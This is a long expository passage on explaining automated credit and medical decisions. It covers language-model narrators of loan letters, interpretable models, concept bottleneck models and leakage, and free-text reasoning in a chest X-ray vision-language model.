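The ratings are expert opinions. Sovrano and colleagues asked ChatGPT for initial scores, then changed every one after reviewing the literature. They warn that the results do not prove legal compliance. Varying the legal weights by up to 0.2 left the order of the methods unchanged, but they did not vary the ratings in that test, and the ratings are the most subjective part. SHAP's perfect score for faithfulness also assumes exact calculation, and many models are too complex for that.

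The ranking is still believable, since LIME's instability is well documented. The exercise also left out interpretable models that make the decision themselves, so the scorecard wasn't rated. The scorecard would probably do very well, because its explanation is the calculation itself.

### The language model as narrator

A template is the simplest way to turn the factors into a letter. *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026) describes a fixed procedure that calculates the SHAP values, converts each factor to a phrase, states the prediction and lists the supporting factors in order. The prose may be stiff, but the program will not reverse a factor's effect unless someone wrote the wrong phrase.

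Alternatively, a language model can write the letter from the calculated factors. It has no effect on the decision, but it can still misreport the reasons.

Narrators reliably copy the reasons they are given. Geng and colleagues gave three language models the ranked factors behind 500 loan predictions from each of two scoring models and asked for the same ranking back. Only one of the 3,000 lists contained an error, which changed delinquencies in the past two years to the past two months. When the language models had to name the four main factors without seeing the ranking, they found only 6 to 23 percent of them on average, unless the prompt included worked examples. Choosing four of the 24 factors at random would find about 17 percent. The lender therefore has to calculate the reasons itself rather than leave the narrator to infer them from the file.

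Writing prose produces more errors than copying lists. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* tested five language models on 400 unfavourable decisions in credit, employment and education, giving them the three main factors in each case. It reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 described the direction of a factor correctly 98.6 percent of the time, GPT-4.1 94.4 percent and the much smaller GPT-4o mini 71.2 percent. If the errors were independent, about one in 24 of Claude's letters and almost two-thirds of GPT-4o mini's would reverse the direction of at least one of the three factors.

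In 86 percent of the reversals, the narrator presented something in the person's favour as a reason for the refusal. In one dataset, having one to five years of work experience always counted in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases. Its explanation was that longer experience suggests commitment, which sounds sensible but was not how the model it was describing worked. Women were twice as likely as men to have that amount of experience, so GPT-4o mini got the direction of the most important factor right for only 37 percent of women, against 70 percent of men.

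*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) gives further evidence that narrators fall back on what usually makes sense. It removed the factor that best matched common expectations from each predictive model and retrained the model. The faithfulness score of an ordinary language model's explanations then fell from 0.74 to 0.60 (random explanations score 0.5), so some of the earlier accuracy had evidently come from good guesses. A version that used software tools to check each claim against the predictive model scored about 0.7 before and after the change.

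A lender can catch many of these errors automatically. Pratama and Tseng propose three checks: every factor in the letter must be one that the narrator received, its direction must match the calculation, and the most important factor must appear. The letter they audited failed all three. It cited the applicant's age, which was not among the main factors supplied to the narrator, reversed the direction of three factors, and omitted the most important one, that she wanted to borrow a full year's income. They recommend sending a template letter whenever a check fails. They examined only one case, so their audit doesn't show how often such failures occur.

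*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) tests a way to repair faulty narratives. A language model reads each narrative and extracts the rank, direction and value it gives for every factor. Ordinary code compares these with the SHAP table, and the model that wrote the narrative gets a list of errors to correct. He and Martens deliberately started with the worst of four runs, in which 31 of 100 narratives contained an error. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 did both the writing and the extraction, only three narratives still had a reported error after the final round.

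However, adding another agent to improve the flow of the prose undid most of the gain and left 25 to 28 faulty narratives. Some of its suggestions changed the order of the factors or reversed their direction because the result read more naturally. A lender that wants pleasant letters should run the factual check after all the editing.

These checks compare the letter with the SHAP table and cannot detect an error in the table. Lenders also face some pressure to use more capable models, since the most expensive narrators were the most accurate. Using one may mean sending applicants' files to an outside company, while the small models that a lender could run itself made more mistakes. But this pressure is much weaker than in the original argument, because the narrator cannot approve or refuse anyone and the lender can always go back to a template.

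### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin would avoid these problems by not using an opaque model. She argues that an explanation simpler than the model must give a different output in some cases, and that an explanation that always matched the model could replace it.

Rudin argues that simpler models need not make worse decisions, because many different models can fit a typical dataset with similar accuracy, and at least one of them is likely to be simple. This is an assumption about the data, and whether a lender finds such a model depends a great deal on which interpretable model it tries.

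Plain logistic regression can be a poor choice even though its decisions can be explained exactly. On Pratama and Tseng's test set, it wrongly refused 570 of 5,095 applicants who went on to repay, whereas a random forest, which averages many decision trees, refused 44. Logistic regression also missed more defaults, 473 compared with 370 for the random forest.

Newer interpretable models come much closer to the accuracy of boosted-tree systems. An explainable boosting machine, or EBM, learns a separate curve for each factor, usually with some extra terms for pairs of factors, and adds up the results. A lender can read off how much each factor contributed to an applicant's score, much as it does from a scorecard. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) ranked six methods by performance on each of 40 datasets. EBM had the best average rank at 2.75,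 just ahead of the boosted-tree systems LightGBM at 2.80 and XGBoost at 3.20. On the 24 real-world datasets, LightGBM led slightly, with an AUC of 0.9094 against 0.9080 for EBM. More compact interpretable models trailed the leaders by 0.6 to 1.4 AUC points, so a model that fits on one page may still be less accurate.

Other comparisons are less favourable. In *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026), XGBoost beat plain additive models, which have a curve for each factor but no interactions, on 12 of 14 datasets that involved predicting a quantity. It beat them on only 5 of 10 that involved choosing a category, as in approving a loan. Letting some curves depend on another factor closed about a third of the gap. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs were among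 the leaders at predicting quantities, and methods designed to produce very sparse models took much longer to train. A lender would have to test several interpretable methods on its own loans, but it has good reason to expect one of them to come close to its opaque model.

A general-purpose model may do worse than either. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 whole tables of labelled examples and asked it to classify new rows without tools or extra training. It averaged about 0.42 on a scale where 0 is the score for always guessing the most common answer and 1 matches the best conventional method. It was the only one of nine methods whose accuracy fell as the number of columns grew. It could find and copy an answer hidden among 60 columns, so the problem wasn't reading the table. Its predictions sometimes did not follow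 the rule it had stated.

Other set-ups do better. Cheng and colleagues' fine-tuned mortgage model performed nearly as well as a strong narrow model. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* reports that a system of three language-model agents beat specialised models at predicting customer departures, patient survival and clicks. The agents write explanations, predict from them and revise the prompts. A language model with tools could also train a boosted-tree model and pass on its output, but then a narrow model would be making the decision again.

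Even an accurate language model may decide on different grounds from the narrow model it replaces. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) found that in financial classification, language models and LightGBM agreed on the direction of a factor's effect only 50 to 60 percent of the time, barely better than chance. A lender that switched to a language model would change how it judges applicants as well as how it explains its judgments. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that language models' explanations of their own decisions help predict their behaviour, but with a scorecard anyone can calculate the next decision exactly.

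### Images, free text and open-ended judgement

All these methods work best when the input consists of facts that people can name. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that decision trees lose their advantage over neural networks when datasets are very large and their features are poorly defined. The clinic's photographs are an example. Even a small image, 224 by 224, contains about 50,000 pixels, and no one can write a reason code for the brightness of one of them. SHAP or LIME can highlight the regions that influenced the diagnosis, but the patient can't tell from a highlighted patch whether the classifier responded to the lesion's colour, its ragged border or a ruler that the doctor placed beside it.

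Counterfactual search can be even less helpful with images. The smallest change that turns "malignant" into "benign" may be scattered pixel adjustments too faint to see. This result accurately describes the classifier's behavior and may show the clinic that the classifier is fragile, but it doesn't give the patient a medical reason for the classification.

Free text falls somewhere in between, because its parts already mean something to a reader. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a method that ranks the sentences and words in a text by their influence on a model's output, then inserts the top ones into a fixed template. A lender could use a similar method to tell an applicant which sentence of her covering letter most influenced the model's output, but not how the model had interpreted that sentence, which is often what she would want to dispute.

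Open-ended judgement is the hardest case for a narrow model. Suppose the applicant writes that she missed her payments while she was in hospital and has since gone back to work. The scorecard has no line for this, and although the lender could add one for illness, it couldn't add one for every circumstance that might excuse a missed payment. Someone would still have to judge whether the excuse is credible and whether the problem is likely to recur. Staff can make that judgement and write down their reasons. If the lender wants to automate it, a general-purpose model is a far more natural choice than it was for adding up points.

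## Concept bottleneck models and the general models used to build them

Reason codes require named factors, but a photograph consists only of pixels. A concept bottleneck model provides named factors by splitting an image classifier into two parts. The first part scores the picture on a list of concepts that people already use, such as an uneven border. The second part makes the decision from those scores alone.

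Researchers tried this design around 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon overtook it in accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived it in the form that most later work follows:

$$c=g(x),\qquad y=f(c)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $g$ is a neural network that produces the concept scores $c$, and $f$ is a much simpler function that turns the scores into a decision $y$. The network $g$ is still opaque, but a doctor can look at the lesion and judge whether its border score is right, which is much harder with only a probability of cancer.

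### A worked lesion example

Take an invented classifier for the clinic that uses four concepts: asymmetry, border, colour and diameter. Each score runs from 0 (no sign of the feature) to 1 (clearly present), and $f$ is a logistic regression, like the credit model described earlier. One lesion gets these scores:

| Concept | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.08 |
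| Border | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Colour | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Diameter | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 |

The contributions add up to 2.24. The model also has a constant, or bias, of −1.8, which leaves 0.44. The logistic function converts this total into a probability:

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.44}}\approx 0.61$$

If the clinic refers every patient above 0.5, this patient gets a referral. The main reasons are the asymmetry and the uneven colour, and a template can put them into a sentence, as it did for the scorecard.

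Suppose the doctor examines the lesion and sees that the uneven colour is only a reflection from a lamp. She sets the colour score to 0 and reruns $f$, without needing a new photograph. The total falls to −0.26 and the probability to about 0.44, so the model no longer recommends a referral. Koh and colleagues call this kind of correction an intervention. The same arithmetic shows that any colour score below 0.26 would have reversed the recommendation, which is a counterfactual explanation.

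An intervention shows how the classifier responds to a score, which may differ from how the disease works. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which can help a model predict arthritis even if reducing the swelling would not improve the arthritis.

### Training the two parts

Koh and colleagues trained their models on images that came with both concept labels and the correct answer, and compared three ways of doing it. In independent training, $g$ learns to predict the concept labels, and $f$ learns to make the decision from those same labels. Only in use does $f$ receive the imperfect scores from $g$. In sequential training, $g$ comes first and $f$ then learns from its scores, mistakes included. Joint training fits both parts together by minimising

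$$L_Y\big(f(g(x)),y\big)+\lambda\sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x),c_j\big)$$

where $L_Y$ penalises wrong decisions, $L_{C_j}$ penalises wrong scores for concept $j$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count. With a small $\lambda$, training can pull a score away from the concept's meaning whenever that improves the decisions.

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy in grading arthritis from knee X-rays. Using ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowed joints, the jointly trained model had a root-mean-square error of 0.418 grades, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network. On photographs of 200 bird species, the ordinary network got 17.5 percent wrong, while the bottleneck models, which used 112 concepts, got 19.9 percent wrong when trained jointly and 24.0 percent when trained independently.

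The X-ray result may overstate how well the method would work for skin cancer, because radiologists use those ten concepts to assign the grade. A pathologist confirms skin cancer under a microscope, and the four items on the checklist are only clues. The clinic should therefore expect to lose some accuracy, as in the bird experiment.

The clinic also can't simply extract the concepts from its existing classifier. When Koh and colleagues tried this with an ordinary bird classifier, 9.3 percent of the concept predictions were wrong, compared with about 3 percent in the bottleneck models.

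Building a concept bottleneck model does not require a general-purpose model. Koh and colleagues adapted two standard image networks, ResNet-18 and Inception-v3, which have roughly 12 million and 25 million parameters. The finished system can give reasons in words only because people chose those words beforehand.

### Labels from people and labels from general models

Labelling is the expensive part. Labelling ten concepts on about 36,000 X-rays requires more than 360,000 judgements by a radiologist. Li and Huai (2026) argue in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* that the cost of expert labels severely restricts the use of such models.

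Labelling photographs for the clinic's four concepts may be affordable. If a dermatologist needed ten seconds to judge each concept in a photograph, labelling 10,000 photographs would take about 111 hours. The manufacturer would also have to pay for more than one opinion on difficult cases, but the expense would still be modest for a medical product. The cost becomes prohibitive when a model has hundreds of concepts or the manufacturer wants to cover many diseases.

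In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) replace the human labels with the output of two general-purpose models. GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, proposes the concepts when prompted, for example, to list the most important features for recognising a class. A program then deletes proposals that are too long, too similar to each other or too close to the name of the class, since "it looks like a melanoma" would not explain a diagnosis of melanoma.

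CLIP, a 2021 vision-language model that cannot generate text, then scores every training image against every remaining concept. It converts the image and the phrase into lists of numbers and measures how closely they match. Oikarinen and colleagues use these scores to train a layer on top of an existing image network, drop any concept the layer fails to learn well, and fit a final layer that uses only 25 to 35 concepts per class. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, the resulting model was 72 percent accurate, compared with 76 percent for the original network.

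The finished system doesn't need GPT-3 or CLIP, unless its builder chose CLIP as the image network, as Oikarinen and colleagues did for two of their five datasets. Building a system this way is an example of distillation, which means training a small model to imitate the outputs of a larger one.

Other versions still use a vision-language model after training. *Language in a Bottle* (2022) has GPT-3 write 500 sentences about each class, for about 20 cents, and feeds CLIP's match scores directly into a single trained layer. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) sorts news articles using their text and pictures. Claude 4.5 Sonnet proposes the concepts, and a version of CLIP stays in the finished system. The first version was 98.1 percent accurate, compared with 98.5 percent for CLIP without a bottleneck.

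*Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromise between human and machine labels. Experts label a small share of the images, and a statistical method called a Gaussian process estimates the remaining labels from those of labelled images that the vision-language model represents similarly. With labels on as little as 1 percent of the data, the concepts were more accurate than those from vision-language models alone. For the clinic, that would mean labelling about 100 photographs instead of 10,000. However, the vision-language model has to process each new image unless the builder distils the result into a smaller network.

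| Version | General models used in building | General model in operation |
|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues | None | None |
| Oikarinen and colleagues | GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) and CLIP (roughly 100–430 million, depending on version) | None, unless CLIP is the image network |
| *Language in a Bottle* | GPT-3 and CLIP | CLIP |
| Moreau and colleagues | Claude 4.5 Sonnet (size undisclosed) and CLIP | CLIP, about 150 million |
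| Debole and colleagues (2026) | CLIP or a similar image model | The same model, unless distilled |

The argument that explanation duties lead to riskier systems depends heavily on whether a general model is used only to build the classifier or also to run it. A model used only for building leaves behind a list of phrases and a file of scores. Nobody at the clinic can use the finished classifier to write malicious code, because it doesn't include the language model that proposed the concepts.

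Running CLIP in the deployed system adds some abilities the system doesn't need. Someone with access to it could search the clinic's photographs for tattoos or guess at patients' ages. But CLIP is less than an eighth the size of the four-billion-parameter mortgage model described earlier, and it can't hold a conversation or carry out a plan. If the list of concepts is fixed and the inputs are only images, the manufacturer can calculate the numbers for each phrase in advance and remove the half of CLIP that processes text.

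The general model's mistakes carry over into the finished system. If CLIP confuses a shadow with an uneven border, a network trained on its scores will learn the same confusion. Li and Huai try to filter out bad labels from Grounding DINO, a model that draws boxes around whatever a phrase describes. Their method statistically guarantees that the accepted concepts are, on average, specific to the class, representative of it and varied. But it calculates all three properties from another model's similarity scores, so a doctor still might not find an accepted concept in the picture.

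### Leakage

Concept scores can also pass information to the decision that isn't part of what the concepts mean, which is called leakage. Suppose doctors tend to place a ruler beside lesions that already worry them. During joint training, the network can improve its diagnoses by raising the diameter score slightly whenever a ruler appears. The patient would then read that her lesion was large, when it was the ruler that had changed the decision.

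Scores with decimal places allow leakage, since the difference between 0.60 and 0.68 can carry a hidden signal. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 prevents most of this but also discards legitimate information about uncertainty. In the lesion example, rounding would raise the total from 0.44 to 0.9 and the probability from 0.61 to 0.71. Independent training is another remedy, because $f$ never learns to use the extra signal. It was less accurate than joint training on the birds, though leakage may well explain part of that difference.

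Moreau and colleagues measure leakage with mutual information, written $I$, which is the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For concept $i$, the leakage about the diagnosis is

$$\text{leakage}_i=\frac{\max\{0,\; I(s_i;y)-I(t_i;y)\}}{H(y)}$$

where $s_i$ is the model's score, $t_i$ is the true label and $H(y)$ is the total uncertainty about the diagnosis. If the true colour labels removed 10 percent of that uncertainty and the model's colour scores removed 25 percent, the leakage would be 0.15. A similar formula measures how much the scores for two concepts reveal about each other beyond their natural correlation. In their news model, concepts that the model detected poorly leaked more.

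*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler test, comparing the model's accuracy with the best achievable from the true concepts alone. If the only relevant concept is "tops", nobody can reliably tell a T-shirt from a pullover from that concept, so a model that can is getting information from somewhere else.

These measures all need correct concept labels, which a builder who relies on CLIP doesn't have. The manufacturer would therefore have to pay experts to label at least a test set, even if general models labelled everything else.

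### Good decisions from bad concepts

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) tested whether vision-language models can replace human labellers. Accuracy depended heavily on the type of image. On bird photographs, on average, 97 percent of the features Grounding DINO reported were in the human labels, and it found 90 percent of the features people had marked. On photographs of celebrities, the best model scored 69 and 67 percent on these measures, respectively. On computer-drawn shapes, CLIP scored about 30 percent on both, probably because such images were unlike its training data.

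Those errors hardly showed in the final decisions. In the celebrity task, the models predicted a person's recorded gender from 39 other attributes, such as hair colour, and every model scored at least 0.95 out of 1. On a separate score for concept accuracy, the model with human labels got 0.75, while the four that relied on vision-language models got between 0.32 and 0.51.

Debole and colleagues also measured leakage by starting with the attributes that reveal least about gender and adding the others one at a time. At each step they compared how well the model's scores predicted the answer with how well the true labels did. On a scale from 0 to 1, leakage was 0.41 for the model with human labels and between 0.42 and 0.99 for the others. But on the birds, the human-labelled model leaked most, at 0.10. Expert labels usually make the concepts more accurate, but they don't prevent leakage.

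Newer vision-language models would probably label many of these images better. Debole and colleagues did not test larger ones because of the computing power required. Skin lesions may still be difficult to label, since few image captions on the internet describe a mole's border the way a dermatologist would.

*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which label-free models were trained to classify everyday photographs using meaningless or irrelevant concepts. Sensible concepts were replaced first with random strings of letters, such as "yeoxs", and then with terms from Roman law, such as "jurisprudentes". The models were still more than 85 percent accurate, so they could apparently recognise a photograph from its scores for concepts that had nothing to do with it.

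The explanation is simple algebra. Many label-free models calculate the concept scores by multiplying the image network's features by a matrix $W_c$, then multiply the scores by a second matrix $W_f$ to reach the decision. Two matrix multiplications in a row are equivalent to one:

$$W_f\,W_c\,h(x)=W\,h(x)$$

where $h(x)$ stands for the features. With enough concepts, training can find a $W_f$ that undoes the effect of $W_c$, whatever the concepts are called. The ImageNet model of Oikarinen and colleagues had 4,505 concepts but only 2,048 features, so its scores had ample room to carry everything in the original network. Four concepts leave far less room, although a yes-or-no diagnosis needs only one number, so some leakage is still possible.

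Tapli and colleagues added a non-linear step before the concept scores, which prevents the two matrices from merging. Irrelevant concepts then lowered accuracy by about 25 percentage points on one dataset, so the choice of concepts mattered again. The change made the models less accurate even with good concepts. Distillation from an ordinary classifier raised accuracy from 82.3 to 85.5 percent, compared with 91.3 percent for the classifier itself. Tapli and colleagues caution that these distilled models still need testing for leakage.

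In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) devised a more direct test. They used drawings of single objects, such as a red striped square, so that the true concepts were known and a fixed rule gave the correct class. They trained each model in the usual way, recorded its accuracy, and then replaced its final layer with the correct rule. If the score for "striped" measures stripes, the rule should work just as well as the trained layer.

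| Source of the concept labels | Accuracy with trained final layer | Accuracy with correct rule |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | 100% | 100% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 100% | 98% |
| DINOv3, an image model | 100% | 78% |
| CLIP | 99% | 54% |
| True labels, but on a very different kind of image | 100% | 21% |
| Grounding DINO | 100% | 4% |

Guessing would give about 3 percent. Grounding DINO did very well on the birds but was almost useless on drawings of shapes against a white background. This failure did not show up in the usual accuracy figure, because the trained final layer had learned to compensate for meaningless scores.

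The row with random errors is encouraging for anyone who hires human labellers, because careless mistakes mostly cancel out in training and the model can still learn the right concept. But if a labelling model makes a systematic mistake, such as marking "boat" whenever it detects water, the network learns that water is part of what "boat" means. A dermatologist who is occasionally distracted may therefore do less damage than a vision-language model that always mistakes hair for an irregular border.

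The 21 percent result illustrates a risk of using training data from another source. A manufacturer might train the concept scores on textbook photographs and sell the product to clinics that take pictures with a phone. Schmalwasser and colleagues propose checking for this problem by training a simple classifier to tell the two sets of images apart, which requires no concept labels from the clinic. In their tests, the more easily the classifier separated the images, the worse the concept scores transferred, with a correlation above 0.9.

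### The case for allowing some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) objects to treating all leakage as a defect. A list of concepts is almost never complete. If a model must identify reptiles and its list doesn't include scales, banning leakage forces it to ignore the most useful feature in the picture. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that people won't accept the resulting loss of accuracy, and that a better aim is "benign leakage", in which the extra information stays separate from the part of each concept that a person can correct.

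The main experiment used the bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 concepts. A model with no leakage was 47.6 percent accurate. A second model had 500 additional scores with no assigned meanings and was trained partly on making decisions with all the named concepts set to their true values. It was 73.3 percent accurate, detected the named concepts about as well as the first, and improved when people corrected them. Of the five scores that mattered most for each species, an average of 4.3 were the same in both models.

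This is good evidence that leakage need not ruin interventions, although critics had often assumed it would. It is a weaker defence of the explanations. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that partial explanations are still useful, and that when concepts are missing, a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either. But a leak-free model's concept scores fully account for its decision, even if they contain too little information about the bird. The other model was 26 percentage points more accurate, but it also had 500 scores that can't be named in an explanation.

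The more accurate model may well be the better tool for a doctor who makes the final diagnosis. Its unnamed scores are a more serious problem for a patient who wants to know why the system referred her, because the reason might be among them. Kalampalikis and colleagues also let unnamed information contribute, but they train the model to rely on the named concepts where possible, and they measure how much each source contributes. A clinic could use this measure to send a case to a doctor whenever the named concepts account for too little of the decision.

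### How much a fixed vocabulary can express

Four concepts that are each present or absent have only 16 possible combinations. The clinic's staff could write all 16 explanations in an afternoon, have a dermatologist approve them, and add a sentence on why each feature matters. These explanations would be about as specific as the short reasons American lenders give, and the clinic would not need a language model to write them.

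*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people make good use of such explanations, in two experiments with 705 people recruited online. One group judged whether emails were fraudulent, and another identified sparrows. The models used six concepts and were right on eight of every ten items. On the sparrow task, people were 73 percent accurate alone, 79 percent when they saw only the model's answer, 82 percent when they also saw the concepts, and 83 percent when they could correct the concepts. The differences among the three kinds of help were too small to be statistically reliable.

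About a third of the people who could correct concepts never did so. Among those who did, accuracy on the birds rose to 86 percent, reliably better than with the answer alone, although they may simply have been more motivated. Correcting concepts did not help with the emails, where the concepts were matters of opinion, such as whether a message had an "operational tone". Clinical models should therefore use features that a doctor can see and check. Bogani and colleagues did not test doctors, who might correct the model more often or have less time to try.

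A fixed list of concepts fails when the real reason isn't on it. Suppose the patient says her mole has doubled in size since the spring. This matters medically, but none of the four concepts covers it, and a single photograph can't show it. The manufacturer could add a visible feature, such as bleeding or a crust, as a fifth concept, but it would need new labels and have to retrain the model. A system that still uses CLIP is easier to extend, because the manufacturer can type in a new phrase and refit one small layer. This gives the manufacturer some reason to keep the general model, though CLIP may not recognise the new feature reliably.

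The list also handles relations between features poorly. A dermatologist might say that a dark patch near one edge worries her because the rest of the mole is pale and regular. The classifier's scores for colour and border cannot capture that, and adding a concept for every such combination would soon make the list too long to check. A vision-language model that writes free text can describe the patch in a sentence, which is its advantage over a concept bottleneck. For a referral based on a settled checklist, the fixed list is enough to state the reasons in words, provided experts have checked that the scores measure what their names suggest.

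## Free-text reasons from language and vision-language models

A vision-language model can write a new description of a dark patch at the edge of a mole, rather than select a prewritten one. Whether the description affects the diagnosis depends partly on which the model produces first.

### Before, after or alongside the decision

Suppose the clinic's system receives a photograph $x$ and must produce a decision $y$ and an explanation $e$. It can do this in three orders:

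| Order | What the system computes | Can the text affect the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Decide, then explain | $p(y\mid x)$, then $p(e\mid x,y)$ | No |
| Explain, then decide | $p(e\mid x)$, then $p(y\mid x,e)$ | Yes, but it may not |
| Both at once | $p(y\mid x)$ and $p(e\mid x)$ separately | No |

Here $p(e\mid x,y)$ is the probability of each possible explanation, given the photograph and the decision.

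A model that decides before it explains learns from examples that contain an input, the correct answer and an explanation of that answer. Its decision is already fixed when it starts writing the explanation, and the two can be only loosely connected. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) gave a language model the correct answer whenever it got a question wrong, and asked it to explain that answer instead. This was a sensible way to get good examples for prompts, but it works only because a language model can write an explanation for an answer it didn't choose.

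A model that gives its reason before its answer is trained on examples written in that order. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token can depend on all the earlier ones. The reason, usually called a chain of thought, is therefore part of the input when the model produces its answer. The reason can change the answer only if it comes first. Even then, the model may not use it if the photograph alone is enough to determine the answer.

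A single language model can't strictly produce the text and the decision at the same time, because it writes in sequence. Designers instead attach two output parts to a shared network, one for the text and one for the decision, and train each on its own labels. The driving model OmniDrive has this design. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) left it out of their tests in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* because the part that plans the car's path never receives the text, so editing the text could not change the path.

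A patient who reads the finished explanation can't tell which order produced it.

### From bird captions to general models

*Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) describes early systems that wrote prose from templates and hand-written rules, long before large language models existed, and later ones that explained a prediction by picking out passages of the input. Free text can express more than templates or selected passages, especially when the reason depends on knowledge that the input doesn't state.

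In 2016, Lisa Anne Hendricks and colleagues trained a network to justify its classification of a bird with a sentence about the bird's visible features. The network classified the bird first and then generated the sentence. The part that generated sentences was trained on captions of bird photographs, so it could describe a beak or a wing but not much else. This is a counterexample to the claim that narrow models cannot produce text, though someone must first collect enough sentences about the model's one subject.

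Collecting the explanations was the hard part. For e-SNLI, a 2018 dataset, people explained in writing why one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. That year, another team published BDD-X, a small set of human-written explanations of what drivers were doing.

Large language models removed the need to collect explanations first. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) divides models into medium-sized ones, typically with up to a billion parameters, which developers trained further for each task, and larger ones that could take on a new task from a prompt. An organisation could simply ask one of the larger models for a reason, and that convenience connects free-text explanations with general-purpose models more than the writing itself does.

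### What a written reason requires

A model that writes reasons needs a vocabulary, some background knowledge, a way to connect its words to the input, and an estimate of what the reader already knows. Broad pretraining (initial training on large and varied data) helps with all of these, but it is more necessary for some than for others.

The vocabulary for these reasons can be small. For the driving model in NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), labellers choose from 15 driving decisions, such as yielding or changing lanes, and build each reason around a compact set of verbs. A model could learn a vocabulary that small from examples of its own task, as the bird network did.

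Background knowledge is harder to supply. A radiologist who sees an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs may suspect heart failure, but that connection isn't in the image or in a list of findings. Staff can write down such connections for a short checklist, as the clinic could for its four skin features, but not for every combination of findings that might appear on an X-ray. A model already trained on a lot of medical text therefore has an advantage.

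Connecting words to the input is a different problem, and broad pretraining solves it less well than one might expect. In *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that both general and medical models often answered questions about medical images worse when they reasoned in writing first than when they answered directly. They attribute this to perception, because the relevant signs are subtle and written reasoning can compound the mistake if the model misreads the image at the start.

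In *S-Chain*, Le-Duc, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had experts mark boxes on 12,000 medical images to show which region each step of reasoning refers to. Training on these boxes made the written reasoning match the images more closely. However, *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) argues that such work improves the reasoning text without testing whether the answer depends on it.

If there is only one kind of reader, such as radiologists or patients, a developer can easily address what they need by training the model on explanations written for them. Knowing what the reader needs is much harder if the reader may ask any question in reply, and a general model is then the obvious choice.

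This division is partly a judgement call. The two systems described next both start from a pretrained general model, so they can't show how well a model trained only on X-rays or only on driving would write.

### A chest X-ray model

Myronenko, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe NV-Reason-CXR-3B, a model that reads chest X-rays, in *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis*. They built it on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a general vision-language model with about three billion parameters, roughly 250 times the size of the smaller image network that Koh and colleagues used for their concept bottleneck models. NV-Reason-CXR-3B writes several hundred words of reasoning and then lists its findings from 14 fixed labels, such as an enlarged heart or a fracture. Myronenko and colleagues present it as an improvement on systems that give labels or reports without showing how they reached them. It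 is a research release, and they do not describe a hospital replacing an existing classifier with it.

Radiologists thought aloud while reading X-rays to provide examples of reasoning. Each case took seven to twelve minutes of speech, and only 100 cases had been collected by September 2025. GPT-OSS-120B, a language model with about 120 billion parameters, then rewrote 100,000 existing hospital reports in the same think-aloud style.

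The rewriting model received only the text of each report, not the X-ray. In the example Myronenko and colleagues publish, the original report mentions a chest tube, a partly collapsed lung, some fluid, an enlarged heart and a clear left side. The rewritten version adds that the windpipe is open and that the collarbones and ribs have no fractures. Nothing in the original report supports these additions, though they may well be true, since a radiologist would probably have reported a fracture. The small model learned to write such sentences from thousands of similar examples. Myronenko and colleagues accept some speculation in the training text so that they have enough of it.

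The next stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model makes several attempts at each X-ray and training favours the attempts that earn the highest reward. The reward was

$$r=r_{\text{correct}}\times r_{\text{format}}+r_{\text{length}}$$

where $r_{\text{correct}}$ is the number of labels that the predicted and true lists share, divided by the number that appear in either. If the true findings are an enlarged heart and fluid, and the model lists an enlarged heart and a fracture, it earns one third. The format term is 1 if the text has the required layout and 0 otherwise. The length term subtracts something from any answer shorter than 400 tokens.

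No part of this reward measures whether the reasoning is true. The reward included a length term because, without it, the model soon learned to cut its reasoning short once the list was correct. This suggests that it didn't need much of the text to reach the answer. The missing parts covered normal findings, such as healthy bones. A patient might still want them, but they seem to have helped the reader more than they affected the decision.

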